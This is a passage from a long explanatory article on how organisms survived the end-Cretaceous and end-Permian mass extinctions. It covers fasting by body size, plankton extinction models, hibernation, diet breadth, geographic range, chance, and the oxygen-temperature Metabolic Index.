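| 100 g | 3 days | 8 days | 275,000 | 2,750 |
| 60 kg | 3 weeks | 8 weeks | 1,900 | 19 |
| 5 tonnes | 4 months | 10 months | 60 | Fewer than 1 |

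The fasting times for the 5-tonne animal are the least reliable, because the formula gives it 37% body fat, far more than a living elephant has. With 10% fat, it would last about two months if active and less than five months at rest. *On the dynamics of mortality and the ephemeral nature of mammalian megafauna* (Rallings, Kempes and Yeakel, 2022) notes that the fat formula fails at extreme body sizes, since it implies that an impossibly large mammal would be all fat.

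None of these mammals could fast through two years of darkness, so active mammals must have found something to eat. Large animals have the advantage in a complete famine lasting a few weeks. This idea, called the fasting endurance hypothesis, is one proposed reason why mammals have tended to evolve larger bodies. But in a long, partial famine, small animals have the advantage. On 1% of the usual food, the 100-gram species still has thousands of members, while the 60-kilogram species is down to 19 and the 5-tonne species is extinct.

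Large animals also breed slowly, so it is harder for them to replace unexpected losses. In the model by Rallings and colleagues, starvation mainly reduces populations of small mammals, while extra deaths from predators or hunting do more damage to populations of large ones. The fasting times also apply only to adults. Young animals have smaller reserves, and a large species dies out if none of its young reach breeding age.

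A resting reptile uses roughly a tenth of the energy of a mammal of the same mass, so it could fast about ten times as long, and the same food would support about ten times as many animals. Scientists still dispute how much energy dinosaurs used. If a 5-tonne dinosaur used energy like a mammal, hunger could easily explain its extinction. If it used energy like a crocodile, adults might have survived the darkness, and heat, cold or the deaths of young would have to explain more of the extinction.

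### Body size in the plankton model

Ying and colleagues applied the same reasoning to plankton. Their model has 112 "functional types", each a combination of a size and a way of feeding. These include phytoplankton, which photosynthesise; zooplankton, which eat other plankton; and mixotrophs, which do both. The model treats planktonic foraminifera as a separate group of zooplankton that need extra resources to build shells. The team first ran the model in a normal Late Cretaceous climate, in which 99 of the types survived, and then simulated the century after the impact.

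In the simulation, the impact raised carbon dioxide by 700 parts per million, its dust added iron and phosphorus to the water, and sunlight dimmed as in the model by Senel's team. Usable light was close to zero in the first year, about 20% of normal in the second, 80% in the third, and back to normal in the fourth. The average sea surface temperature fell from 26.4 °C to 12.3 °C within three years.

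In most ocean models, plankton never die out. A population can shrink almost to nothing and then multiply again when the light returns. Ying and colleagues added an extinction threshold, so their model permanently removes any type whose total biomass falls below that of a single individual. The threshold is higher for larger types because each individual contains more biomass. A cell ten times as wide as another has about a thousand times the volume, so its population needs far more biomass to avoid removal.

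In the simulation, 78% of the types died out:

| Group | Types before the impact | Types after it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | 23 | 8 | 65% |
| Mixotrophs | 29 | 9 | 69% |
| Zooplankton other than foraminifera | 31 | 5 | 84% |
| Planktonic foraminifera | 16 | 0 | 100% |

All the surviving plankton were 2.5 micrometres across or smaller, about a third the width of a red blood cell. They were most common at high latitudes, where sunlight decreased by a smaller absolute amount and the plankton already contained more chlorophyll for their mass, which helped them use dim light.

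The team then changed the conditions separately. Dimmer sunlight and the cooling it caused produced most of the extinction, while the rise in carbon dioxide produced almost none. In the model, darkness caused most of the losses even without the cooling, by starving the plankton. Cooling alone killed off types mainly in cold regions such as the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific.

The effect of size is less certain, because the model's extinction threshold already depends on size. Ying and colleagues also tried three thresholds that were the same for every type, and none reproduced the fossil pattern. This is good evidence that size mattered, but it does not show that the chosen threshold is realistic. The model tracks biomass per volume of water, so the threshold seems to amount to about one individual per cubic metre. A real species with one individual per thousand cubic metres would still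 have trillions of members across the ocean.

The fossils also suggest that the model overestimates extinction. A few planktonic foraminifera survived, whereas none did in the model. Diatoms, dinoflagellates and radiolarians, three groups of single-celled plankton, survived relatively well, although most are much wider than 2.5 micrometres. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that large diatoms survived while smaller nannoplankton (tiny algae, most with chalky plates) died out. They conclude that among phytoplankton, a species' need for light probably mattered more than its size. They also think the model overestimates losses of foraminifera and nannoplankton because it leaves out species adapted to coasts.

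A functional type can stand for many species, so losing 78% of types does not mean that 78% of species were lost. The model also treats plankton as evenly spread through the mixed layer, which was 750 metres deep in the simulation, so it cannot show what happened to species that needed a particular depth. Fewer types would presumably have starved at the light levels in Kaiho's simulations, which allowed some photosynthesis near the surface.

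The model leaves out the sulfuric and nitric acids from the impact and, most importantly, any direct harm from acidic water, so the run with extra carbon dioxide cannot show that acidity was harmless. Ying and colleagues argue separately that acidity was not the main cause of death. In their simulation, most of the sea surface never became acidic enough to dissolve shells, and acidity increased most near the poles, where some shelled plankton fared better than in the tropics. But acidity could still have weakened organisms that were already starving.

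### The five-kilogram rule

Palaeontologists often put the upper size limit for survivors on land at about 5 kilograms, though some say 10. The limit does not apply to fresh water, where much larger crocodilians and turtles survived. Many small mammals, lizards and birds still died out.

The rule fits the population figures above, but it is weak evidence that size determined which animals survived. Most large land animals at the time were dinosaurs or pterosaurs, so they shared other traits besides size. For example, few of them could burrow or shelter in water, as far as anyone knows. An extinction that killed dinosaurs for any reason would have removed nearly all the large land animals and made it look as if there were a size limit.

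A large land animal from another group would therefore be a useful test. *A new notosuchian crocodyliform from the Early Palaeocene of Patagonia* (Bravo, Pol and colleagues, 2025) describes *Tewkensuchus salamanquensis*, a relative of crocodiles that probably hunted on land. It belonged to the notosuchians, a varied group of mostly land-dwelling reptiles. Only one notosuchian lineage is known to have survived the extinction. *Tewkensuchus* lived in what is now Argentina between 63.8 and 63.2 million years ago, more than two million years after the impact, and its estimated mass is about 300 kilograms. By reconstructing sizes across the family tree, Bravo's team estimated that its ancestors weighed between 332 and 443 kilograms at the time of the extinction.

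The *Tewkensuchus* fossil consists of part of the skull roof, some teeth, broken vertebrae and toe bones. To estimate the animal's mass, Bravo and colleagues measured the frontal bone, which lies between the eyes, and used more complete skulls from five related animals to estimate a skull length of about 52 centimetres. They then assumed that the skull was in the same proportion to the body as in living crocodilians. They call these estimates rough approximations, but even if the mass estimate were several times too high, the animal would still be far above the 5-kilogram limit.

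The size of its ancestors is much less certain. The method finds the ancestral sizes that require the least total change to produce the known animals. *Tewkensuchus* and several later relatives were large, as were many baurusuchians, a closely related Cretaceous group that included one animal weighing almost 280 kilograms. The method therefore estimates that the ancestors in between were also large. But the only Cretaceous member of the surviving lineage in the analysis, *Ogresuchus* from Spain, was about a metre long and weighed about 9 kilograms. Including it did not change the result, because the method treats it as a small side branch from a line of large animals.

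Two million years is long enough for a small survivor to have evolved into a large animal. Growing from 9 to 300 kilograms in 2.2 million years requires an average increase of only about 0.0016% per generation, assuming ten-year generations. Bravo and colleagues recognise this possibility, and also that the ancestors may have lived partly in water and then moved onto land, but they consider a large land-dwelling ancestor the most likely explanation. The evidence is strong that a lineage of land crocodiles survived, but only suggestive that its members were large at the time. A large fossil of this lineage from just below the boundary would greatly strengthen the case that the survivors were large, and several small ones would weaken it.

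If large animals did survive, low energy needs could explain how. A resting 300-kilogram mammal would last 70 to 95 days by the starvation formula, depending on how much fat it had. A reptile that used a tenth of the energy would last about two to two and a half years, which is longer than the darkness in Senel's model. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes the reptile had a mammal's proportions of fat and muscle. Low energy needs also cannot explain why the baurusuchians died out, since they were similar in size and probably used energy at a similar rate. Bravo and colleagues suggest that conditions may have been milder in the Southern Hemisphere, but baurusuchians lived in South America too.

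### Size bias in other groups

Small animals did not have a general advantage in the sea. Payne and colleagues report no size bias among clams or snails at the end of the Cretaceous. Feng, Song and colleagues (2024), in *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions*, say that an earlier study led by Payne found small molluscs more likely to die out in both extinctions. They note that such studies gave each genus the size of its largest known specimen, even if that specimen lived long before or after the extinction.

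Among foraminifera, by contrast, larger genera were more likely to die out. Feng and colleagues measured seabed species using specimens from the time of each extinction. The median volume of the genera that died out was 3.5 times that of the survivors at the end of the Permian and 3.9 times at the end of the Cretaceous. A foraminifer with 3.9 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide. Size still predicted extinction after the team allowed for each genus's geographic range and number of species.

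Feng and colleagues propose that large foraminifera suffocated. Oxygen enters through the cell's surface and must diffuse to the centre. For a sphere that uses oxygen at a steady rate, the maximum viable width is proportional to the square root of the oxygen level outside, so a quarter of the oxygen allows half the width. They simulated water with a fortieth of the oxygen in well-oxygenated seawater. Oxygen could travel only about 180 micrometres into a spherical cell, so the centre of any cell more than about 360 micrometres wide would have had none.

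This fits the end-Permian extinction, when the sea lost much of its oxygen, better than the end-Cretaceous one, when darkness seems to have mattered more. Many large foraminifera get food from algae living inside them, and darkness would have cut off that supply. Feng and colleagues accept this as an additional cause, so the similar size biases in the two extinctions may have had different causes. The team found no significant size bias in two other mass extinctions. Most foraminifera were already small before those extinctions, so there were few large ones to lose.

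On land, the relatives of mammals were smaller just after the end-Permian extinction. *Body Size Reductions in Nonmammalian Eutheriodont Therapsids (Synapsida)* (Huttenlocker, 2014) covers 347 skulls from 72 species of therocephalians and cynodonts, two groups that included many predators. In the Karoo Basin of South Africa, their average size fell sharply just after the extinction and rose again later. Poor preservation is unlikely to explain the drop, because the rocks laid down after the extinction are coarser, which should favour large, sturdy bones over small ones.

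Palaeontologists call such a drop in size the Lilliput effect. It can happen when large species die out, surviving lineages shrink or new small species evolve. Huttenlocker found that the main cause was the loss of medium-sized and large predators. Several of the small lineages already existed before the extinction, and he found no sign of a burst of new ones. At least one large predator, *Moschorhinus*, also became smaller. So did the plant-eater *Lystrosaurus*, which may have used torpor and bred at a young age.

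This does not show how much being small improved the odds of survival. Only four of the genera in the Karoo are known to have survived, too few for the statistical test Huttenlocker wanted to use. Therocephalians had also been getting smaller for millions of years, so the extinction may have reinforced an existing trend. Large predators are also vulnerable because they need large territories and depend on prey that may itself be scarce.

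### Hibernation

An animal can also reduce its energy needs by becoming dormant. *Phoenix from the Ashes*, a paper on the evolution of warm-bloodedness in mammals, reports that hibernators can cut their energy use to less than 5% of the normal resting rate. Suppose 40 grams of a 100-gram mammal is fat. Pure fat releases about 36,000 joules per gram, so the animal's fat would last 29 days at the normal resting rate and about 19 months at 5% of that rate, not far short of the two years of darkness.

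Most small hibernators cannot last 19 months because they wake every week or two and warm up before cooling down again, which uses most of their stored energy. If waking used three-quarters of that energy, they would last about five months. Biologists think hibernators wake to repair damage or restore chemical balances that drift during torpor. If so, staying cold without waking would be dangerous.

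Lovegrove, Lobban and Levesque (2014), in *Mammal survival at the Cretaceous–Palaeogene boundary*, studied the common tenrec, an insect-eating mammal from Madagascar about the size of a rabbit. Sensors recorded the body temperature of wild tenrecs during nine months of hibernation and showed no sign that they woke. The researchers suggest that the ancestor of living placental mammals, an insect-eater they estimate weighed between 6 and 245 grams, survived the end-Cretaceous extinction by hibernating in the same way.

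The observation rests on very few animals. The team fitted devices to 15 tenrecs, according to Live Science's picture essay *Photos*. Hopkin reports in *Mammals Might Have Slept Through Dino Destroyer* that dogs, snakes and poachers killed most of them, and that only a couple reached the end of the nine months. That is enough to show that such hibernation is possible, but not how often tenrecs survive it.

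A hibernating tenrec's body is about as warm as the surrounding soil, and Lovegrove and colleagues found no waking at body temperatures above 22 °C. They concluded that the damage repaired by waking may not occur at those temperatures. This result is harder to apply to the impact winter, which would have chilled the soil and cooled a shallow burrow within months. Ancient mammals might have had to wake periodically, as hibernators in cold climates do today. In warmer soil they could have avoided waking, but they would probably have burned fat faster because metabolism speeds up with temperature.

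Nine months of hibernation would also have covered less than half of two years of darkness, and animals that emerged before it ended would still have needed food, such as worms or insects that lived on detritus. Animals must fatten up before a long hibernation, and the impact came without warning. A mammal that had just finished hibernating would have been thin, while one about to start would have had enough fat to last for months. The seasons are opposite in the two hemispheres, so hibernators may have had much better odds in one than in the other.

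The ancestor may plausibly have been able to hibernate, but this is unproven. *Immune Tuning in Extreme Environments* describes tenrecs as resembling an early placental mammal. Even when they are active, their body temperature can vary by 20 °C and their resting oxygen use can vary 25-fold. But tenrecs, like all other mammals, have kept evolving since the extinction, so their hibernation could be a later adaptation. Better evidence is that echidnas, some marsupials and several groups of placentals hibernate. Either their common ancestors could already enter torpor, or the ability evolved several times.

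There is some evidence that torpor helps animals survive fires. Nowack, Cooper and Geiser (2016), in *Cool echidnas survive the fire*, tracked echidnas before, during and after a planned burn in Australia. All but one of the echidnas in the burn area survived. *More functions of torpor and their roles in a changing world* reports that echidnas were also among the few survivors of a severe wildfire. However, echidnas also shelter from fire, so neither case separates the benefit of torpor from that of a good hiding place. A planned burn is also much milder than the heat pulse, and surviving one does not show that an animal can go without food for months.

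Hibernation was not essential for surviving the impact winter. Several lineages of modern birds survived it, but only one living bird, the common poorwill of North America, is known to hibernate for weeks at a time. The ability to hibernate may not have been enough on its own either. Some living marsupials hibernate, and the North American marsupials of the Cretaceous may also have been able to, but most of them died out at the end of the period.

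### Resting cysts in plankton

Dormancy is easier for single-celled organisms because they have little to maintain. When conditions worsen, many dinoflagellates form a cyst, a resting cell with a tough wall, which sinks to the seabed. Some diatoms also form resting cells. Ying and colleagues suggest that dormancy reduced these organisms' energy needs during the darkness, and cite an experiment in which phytoplankton grew again after about a century dormant. A species whose resting cells survive that long could outlast two years without light even if every active cell died.

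The ability to form cysts could help explain why diatoms and dinoflagellates survived better than the model predicts for cells of their size. The model distinguishes plankton mainly by size and feeding, so it doesn't account for any benefit from cysts. But both groups also cope well with dim, turbulent water, and it is hard to tell from fossils how much each advantage helped. Radiolarians also did relatively well, though they are not known to form long-lasting cysts.

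Cysts work best in shallow water. On a continental shelf, waves and currents can stir them back up into the light. In the open ocean, a cyst may sink several kilometres and has little chance of returning. If cysts were important, coastal species that formed them should have survived more often than close relatives in the open ocean.

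## Broad diets, wide ranges and chance

Small bodies and dormancy reduce the amount of food an animal needs, while a broad diet improves its chance of finding some. Biologists call a species that can use many foods or habitats a generalist, but breadth of diet and breadth of habitat are separate traits, and a wide geographic range is a third. A moth whose caterpillars eat only oak leaves can live across a continent, while a rat on a small island may eat almost anything and still have a tiny range. A varied diet helps if only some foods run out, tolerance of many habitats helps if only some habitats disappear, and a wide range helps if the damage is worse in some places than in others.

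### Diets of insects and mammals

Fossil leaves provide some of the best evidence that a broad diet helped. Leaf miners are insect larvae that tunnel inside leaves, leaving distinctive trails. Most eat one plant species or a few close relatives. Science News' *With dinosaurs out of the way, mammals had a chance to thrive* reports that Michael Donovan of Penn State examined 3,646 fossil leaves from Patagonia that dated from before and after the Chicxulub impact. The types of mine present before the impact vanished, and new ones appeared later, but damage by insects that eat many kinds of plant continued throughout. Leaves from North Dakota also show a heavy loss of leaf miners.

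This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of a broad diet. Researchers can identify fairly closely which kind of insect made a leaf mine, but many different insects can chew similar holes in a leaf. If one generalist died out and another replaced it, the damage might look the same.

Most evidence of early mammals' diets comes from their teeth. Gregory Wilson and Stephanie Smith of the University of Washington compared living mammals' teeth with fossil teeth from Montana that spanned the 1.2 million years after the impact. For the first 200,000 years, the mammals tended to have sharp, pointed teeth suited to eating insects. Insects that lived on dead matter could have fed these mammals while plants were scarce. But a mammal that eats only insects is a specialist, so the teeth are evidence that eating the right food helped mammals survive, rather than eating many foods. To work out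 how much eating insects improved the odds of survival, researchers also need to know how common insect-eaters were before the impact.

Before the impact, metatherians, the group that includes marsupials, had the most varied teeth of any mammals. According to *The origin and early evolution of metatherian mammals*, their molars in Montana varied more than twice as much in shape as those of eutherians, the group that includes placental mammals. Metatherians still suffered heavy losses in North America, including the 5-kilogram *Didelphodon*, which had a bite strong enough to crush bones and shells. Varied teeth across a group do not show that its species were generalists, because each species may have eaten only a few things.

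García-Girón, Chiarenza and colleagues (2022) reconstructed whole food webs in *Shifts in food webs and niche stability shaped survivorship and extinction*. They compiled about 1,600 fossil records of more than 470 genera of land and freshwater vertebrates from western North America, and sorted the animals into 15 groups by size, habitat and diet. They divided the record into two intervals before the impact and one after. Fossils rarely show which animal ate which, so the team inferred connections from geography. For example, they linked small plant-eaters to small predators if sites with different small plant-eaters also tended to have different small predators, even after correcting for climate and uneven fossil collecting.

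By this measure, very small plant-eaters and small meat-eaters on land became almost ten times as influential in the last few million years before the impact. After it, their influence relative to omnivores fell by half. García-Girón and colleagues take this as evidence that animals with broad diets did better. The evidence is indirect, because a group's influence in such a network does not show how many of its species survived. The interval after the impact also lasted 4.4 million years, so the results for it mainly reflect the recovery.

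The same study measured "niche breadth", the range of habitats (climates and vegetation) in which a species' fossils occur. Before the impact, most small land animals, including most mammals, were spreading into a wider range of conditions, while the dinosaurs' niches stayed much the same. García-Girón and colleagues suggest that this flexibility helped the small animals survive.

However, a stable niche can also be broad. The largest plant-eating dinosaurs may have been especially widespread in North America, yet all of them died out, so a broad habitat was not enough to save animals of that size. The study cannot show whether a broad habitat helped smaller animals, because it follows groups through time instead of comparing individual survivors with victims.

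### Seeds and fruit

An animal that eats one long-lasting food may do better in a famine than one that eats many perishable foods. *Dental Disparity and Ecological Stability in Bird-like Dinosaurs* (Larson, Brown and Evans, 2016) uses this idea to explain why modern birds survived when their closest relatives did not. Earth Magazine's *Seeds may have saved bird-like dinosaurs from extinction* reports that the variety of teeth among the small bird-like dinosaurs studied stayed high over the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous, which suggests that these dinosaurs were thriving until they suddenly died out. The researchers proposed that the ancestors of modern birds survived because they had toothless beaks and could eat seeds, which Larson told Science News could have remained available for decades.

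This might help explain why the relatives of pheasants and quail survived, which shelter does not explain well. Living pheasants and quail eat seeds, but their Cretaceous relatives would still have had to escape the heat pulse before stored food could help them.

There is little evidence for seed-eating, because the teeth of extinct dinosaurs cannot show what toothless birds ate. A toothless beak was also not enough for survival. *Fruit-eating adaptations in a Late Cretaceous oviraptorosaur (Theropoda)* (Funston, Dudgeon and colleagues, 2026) describes *Infernogallus jamesi*, a beaked dinosaur from Montana and the Dakotas that weighed about 12 kilograms. Growth marks in its bones show it was an adult, probably about seven years old.

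*Infernogallus* had a weak bite, but its lower jaw could slide back and forth by up to 15 millimetres, about a seventh of its skull's length. Ridges on the jaw and palate would have mashed soft food as the jaw moved. Funston and colleagues compared the directions of its jaw muscles with those of other dinosaurs and birds. The closest living match they found was Pesquet's parrot, which eats fruit flesh and discards the seeds. Most other parrots crack the seeds open, which takes a powerful bite.

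Like the birds that survived, *Infernogallus* was quite small, ate plants and probably had a bird-like metabolism. Funston and colleagues suggest that diet explains why it died out and those birds didn't. Fruit flesh is seasonal and soon rots, but the seeds inside can last for years.

*Infernogallus* may have died out for other reasons. Funston and colleagues put it below a proposed size limit for survivors, but that limit must be higher than the usual 5 or 10 kilograms, which would make it too large to survive whatever it ate. Its diet is also inferred from its skull, without preserved stomach contents, and may have included other soft plants. García-Girón and colleagues mention some small dinosaurs and archaic birds that died out even though they were no larger than many of the mammals that survived. Their deaths are stronger evidence that a small body was not enough.

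### When a wide range helps

A wide range protects a species from local disasters. In a series of papers starting in 1986, the palaeontologist David Jablonski studied whether it also does so in mass extinctions. *Non-selectivity in extinction of bivalves in the Late Cretaceous* (McClure and Bohonak, 1995) summarises his results for molluscs. In ordinary times, a genus was less likely to die out if its individual species had wide ranges or if it contained many species. Neither advantage seemed to help at the end of the Cretaceous.

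The table shows how a wide range could stop helping a species survive. The example is a hypothetical species that dies out only if it disappears from every area where it lives.

| Areas occupied | Chance of survival if each area has a separate 50% risk | If each area has a separate 95% risk | If one event has a 95% chance of killing the species everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
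| 5 | 97% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 5% |

The first column shows survival chances in conditions like ordinary times, when most disasters are local. The other two represent mass extinctions. Living in many areas still helps if the species can die out in one and survive in another, but not if the same event kills it everywhere. The end-Cretaceous extinction probably fell between these extremes, since the darkness was worldwide but the heat and cold varied from place to place.

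Jablonski found that genera with a wide overall range did survive the mass extinction better than those confined to small regions, although the range of a genus mattered little in ordinary times. This may be because a genus spread across several continents often includes species adapted to different climates. One of them may happen to tolerate the conditions in a place that escapes the worst damage, and the genus then survives even if most of its species die out.

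Mammals seem to be an exception to Jablonski's result for individual species. Longrich, Scriberas and Wills (2016), in *Severe extinction and rapid recovery of mammals across the Cretaceous-Palaeogene boundary*, studied 59 North American species and found that widespread, common ones were more likely to survive. But this pattern depends on only four surviving species.

Rarity also distorts counts of extinct species. Longrich and colleagues point out that a rare species that died out may have left no known fossils, which makes the extinction look milder than it was. But rare survivors may also be missing from rocks formed after the extinction, and counting them as extinct would exaggerate the advantage of being common.

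*Tetrapod species–area relationships across the Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction* gives another reason for caution. It reports that the land vertebrates of North America became more distinct from region to region. Communities should have become more alike if species with small ranges had died out and widespread ones had survived. Rapid evolution might explain this result. In a statement from the University of Bath (2016), Longrich said mammals evolved in different directions in different places, so that the species in Montana differed from those in nearby Wyoming. New local species could therefore have hidden an earlier period when the same few survivors lived everywhere.

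Being common did not guarantee survival in the sea. Most of Antarctica's most abundant molluscs disappear from the fossil record just below the boundary, according to *Macrofossil evidence for a rapid and severe Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction in Antarctica*. Aberhan and Kiessling (2014), in *Rebuilding Biodiversity of Patagonian Marine Molluscs after the End-Cretaceous Mass Extinction*, found that many of the molluscs that dominated the Patagonian seabed after the extinction had been rare before it. Rare species did not necessarily have better odds, because many others may have died out without leaving a fossil.

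### Clams and chance

If survivors and victims have the same mix of traits, survival may have been largely a matter of chance. McClure and Bohonak tested this on 67 genera of bivalves (clams and their relatives) from the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of North America. They recorded ten traits, including how each genus fed, how deep it burrowed, its size, the water depth and temperature it lived in, and how common it was. None had a statistically significant link to survival, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.78. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the trait had no effect, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

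Information was missing for many genera, so each test used only 21 to 60 of them, too few to rule out moderate effects. Suppose 15 of 25 burrowing genera survived, compared with 10 of 25 others. The burrowers would have had 2.25 times the odds of survival, but the p-value would be about 0.26. It would fall below 0.05 only if at least 17 burrowers and no more than 8 others survived, an odds ratio of about 4.5. The study is reasonable evidence against very strong effects, but it could easily have missed a trait that doubled the odds of survival.

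McClure and Bohonak note that a larger, worldwide study by Jablonski and David Raup, published the same year, also found no link between survival and size, water depth or living buried in the seabed. Traits could still have mattered in particular places. After the extinction, bivalves that feed on organic matter in mud dominated a site in Texas, while filter feeders dominated one in Alabama. If different traits helped in different places, their effects could cancel out when researchers combine data from the sites.

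Edie, Collins and Jablonski (2025), in *The end-Cretaceous mass extinction restructured functional diversity*, studied marine bivalves worldwide. Of 438 genera, 266 (61%) died out. The team divided the genera into 37 functional groups by how they fed, where they lived relative to the seabed surface, whether they attached themselves to something, and how they moved. Only two groups (5%) disappeared.

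These losses fit McClure and Bohonak's result because a functional group survives if any of its genera does. Suppose every genus had a 39% chance of survival, regardless of how it lived. The chance of a group disappearing would be 61% if it had one genus, 23% if it had three, and less than 1% if it had ten. Most genera can therefore die out at random while most ways of life continue.

Chance does not fully explain the result, though. When Edie and colleagues simulated random losses, 96% of the simulations removed three or more functional groups, almost always ones with few genera. In reality, every group with ten or fewer genera survived. This suggests that something protected the small groups, but the team could not explain their survival by how the animals fed or how many distantly related families a group contained. They propose that geographic range or physiology may have mattered.

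Marine animals more generally show a similar pattern. *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals* reports that the end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions each removed only five marine ways of life. The end-Permian losses fell most heavily on ways of life with many genera.

Edie and colleagues also argue that a collapse of photosynthesis was not the main cause of the bivalve extinctions, because bivalves that fed on organic matter in mud survived no better overall than filter feeders. This argument assumes that the mud feeders could have outlasted the darkness. If they would have starved within months, as Levinton proposed, a collapse could have killed both kinds. Bivalves thought to have had algae living in their tissues did worst, with only one genus surviving. Darkness would explain this well, but Edie and colleagues suggest that such animals may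 have suffered because they can live in only a narrow range of environments. Researchers also dispute whether the largest group of them, the extinct rudists, relied on algae at all.

### Survival of a group and survival of its members

Mammals survived the end-Cretaceous extinction as a group, but Longrich and colleagues estimate that 93% of North American mammal species and 86% of genera died out. According to the University of Bath's statement, mammals suffered more than lizards, turtles or crocodilians. These losses are easy to underestimate because mammals recovered quickly. Within 300,000 years, North America had twice as many mammal species as before the impact.

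Other estimates of the losses are lower. Wilson found that at least 75% of mammal species in his Montana study area died out. In Earth Magazine's *Mammals hit harder than thought by end-Cretaceous extinction*, Longrich said that studies of a single area can miss extinctions of species that lived only elsewhere. But even in Archibald's count of lineages, in which more survived, 15 of 27 mammal species left no known descendants.

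A large group can survive even when each of its members is very likely to die. Four survivors out of 59 species is a survival rate of about 7%. If every species had independently had that chance, the probability that at least one would survive is:

1 − (55 ÷ 59)^59 = 0.98

Mammals as a group would have had a 98% chance of survival, although any given species had only a 7% chance. Similarly, if a species had 1,000 separate populations, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of survival, the species would have a 63% chance of surviving, but any one population would almost certainly die out. A group's chances would be lower if the same event could kill many of its members at once, and each member's chances would be no better.

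Worldwide totals can be misleading, as the metatherians show. Across the boundary, the number of known species fell only from 25 to 23 worldwide, but in North America it fell by 66%, to eight, while in South America it rose to 15. Palaeontologists have explored few South American sites of this age, so some of the increase there may reflect missing Cretaceous fossils. A North American species probably had no better than a one-in-three chance of survival, and less if some of the eight species found there afterwards had evolved since the impact. Calculated from the worldwide totals, its chance would be about 92%.

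## Surviving the long heat after the end-Permian extinction

The heat after the end-Permian extinction lasted about five million years, far too long for organisms to wait out by fasting or lying dormant. A lineage could survive only by tolerating the heat or by living and breeding somewhere that stayed cool enough.

### Why the heat lasted

Volcanoes constantly release some carbon dioxide, and two slow processes remove it. Plants absorb carbon, and mud or peat buries part of it before it can decay. Rainwater also breaks down silicate rock in a reaction that uses up carbon dioxide, and the products eventually form carbonate minerals in the sea. This weathering speeds up in a warm, wet climate, so carbon dioxide should have fallen back within about 100,000 years of the Siberian eruptions.

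Xu and colleagues argue that the loss of plants weakened both processes. Plants help to break down rock, so bare ground weathers more slowly. If weathering removed half as much carbon as before at any given temperature, and each degree of warming increased removal by 7%, the climate would have to be about 10 °C warmer before removal matched volcanic emissions again. It would stay that warm until the plants returned.

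The team estimated how much plant growth fell by mapping fossil plants, extending the map across each climate zone, and assigning each area the productivity of the most similar living vegetation. In most lowlands at low and middle latitudes, ground cover no more than 2 metres high replaced forests up to 50 metres high.

| Stage | Began (million years ago) | Plant growth on land (petagrams of carbon a year) |
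|---|---|---|
| Changhsingian (end of the Permian) | About 254 | 54–63 |
| Induan (start of the Triassic) | 251.9 | 13–20 |
| Olenekian | 249.9 | 25–32 |
| Anisian (start of the Middle Triassic) | 246.7 | 54–64 |

Growth fell by about 70% and took roughly five million years to recover. Species losses were heavier at low and middle latitudes (86%) than nearer the poles (66%).

The team ran a model of the climate and carbon cycle with and without this loss of plants. With plant cover held steady, carbon dioxide doubled to about 3,000 parts per million during the eruptions and then declined. With the loss included, it settled at around 7,000, and the surface at the equator reached 33–34 °C over about five million years. The model warms unusually little for a given rise in carbon dioxide, so 7,000 is probably too high.

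These results show that losing so many plants could have kept the planet hot, but they are weaker evidence that it did, because the vegetation for each stage was an input to the model, not a prediction. If something else had kept the climate hot, plants would also have been slow to return, and the fossils would look much the same. There is independent evidence that sediments buried less plant carbon: coal stopped forming for millions of years, and the carbon isotopes in marine rocks generally fit the model better when the plants are missing. But slower weathering caused more of the model's warming than reduced burial did, and it is harder to check because strontium isotopes, which respond to weathering, barely differ between the two runs.

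Other explanations for the long heat involve slow erosion or the chemistry of the sea. Slow erosion would have exposed less fresh rock to the rain. In a sea rich in dissolved silica, the products of weathering could have formed clay instead of carbonate, removing less carbon dioxide. Xu and colleagues accept that both conditions may have contributed, but they see no obvious reason for either to last five million years and then end. The Siberian volcanoes may also have erupted again about two million years after the main phase, but by the usual reckoning one more pulse should have added only about 100,000 years of heat.

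*Subsequent biotic crises delayed marine recovery following the late Permian mass extinction* (Foster, Danise and colleagues, 2017) reports two later periods of elevated extinction on the seabed of what is now northern Italy, one late in the Induan and the other partway through the Olenekian. A species that survived the first crisis could still have died out in one of these.

### The Metabolic Index

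The Metabolic Index measures how warming and a loss of oxygen combine to harm marine animals. It is the ratio of the oxygen an animal can obtain in a place to the oxygen it needs there at rest:

Φ = A × p ÷ exp[−(E ÷ k) × (1/T − 1/T₀)]

Here p is the oxygen pressure in the water, T is the temperature in kelvin, T₀ is a reference temperature (288 K, or 15 °C) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin. A and E depend on the species. At 15 °C, a resting animal needs an oxygen pressure of at least 1 ÷ A to survive, and E measures how steeply that minimum rises with temperature.

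An index of 1 means that an animal can get just enough oxygen to survive at rest. To feed, breed and defend itself, it needs an index of about 1.5 to 7, depending on the species. In *Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction*, Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018) estimated the other traits for 61 living species. The minimum pressure averaged about 4.5 kilopascals (kPa), and E averaged about 0.4 electronvolts. The table applies these averages to water that starts at 15 °C with plenty of oxygen.

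| Water | Oxygen pressure | Minimum needed at rest | Metabolic Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 20 kPa | 4.5 kPa | 4.4 |
| 25 °C | 20 kPa | 7.7 kPa | 2.6 |
| 15 °C, with 40% less oxygen | 12 kPa | 4.5 kPa | 2.7 |
| 25 °C, with 40% less oxygen | 12 kPa | 7.7 kPa | 1.6 |

An animal that needs an index of 2 could survive either the warming or the loss of oxygen, but not both together.

The index also suggests that extinction should have been worst near the poles. Suppose two species have these average traits, but a sluggish one needs an index of 2 and an active one needs 4. In tropical water at 25 °C the index is 2.6, so only the sluggish species can live there. In polar water at 5 °C the index is 7.9, high enough for both. If the whole sea warms by 10 °C and polar water also loses 40% of its oxygen, the index falls to 1.6 in the tropics and 2.7 near the poles. The sluggish species can then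 live only near the poles, if it gets there, and the active species can't live in either place.

### Extinction by latitude

Penn and colleagues raised greenhouse gases in a climate model of the late Permian world and ran it for 3,000 years. Surface water in the tropical Tethys Sea warmed by about 11 °C, the ocean lost 76% of its oxygen, and the share of the seabed without oxygen rose from about 0.1% to 40%. A species with average traits lost more than 90% of its habitat in the top kilometre of the sea.

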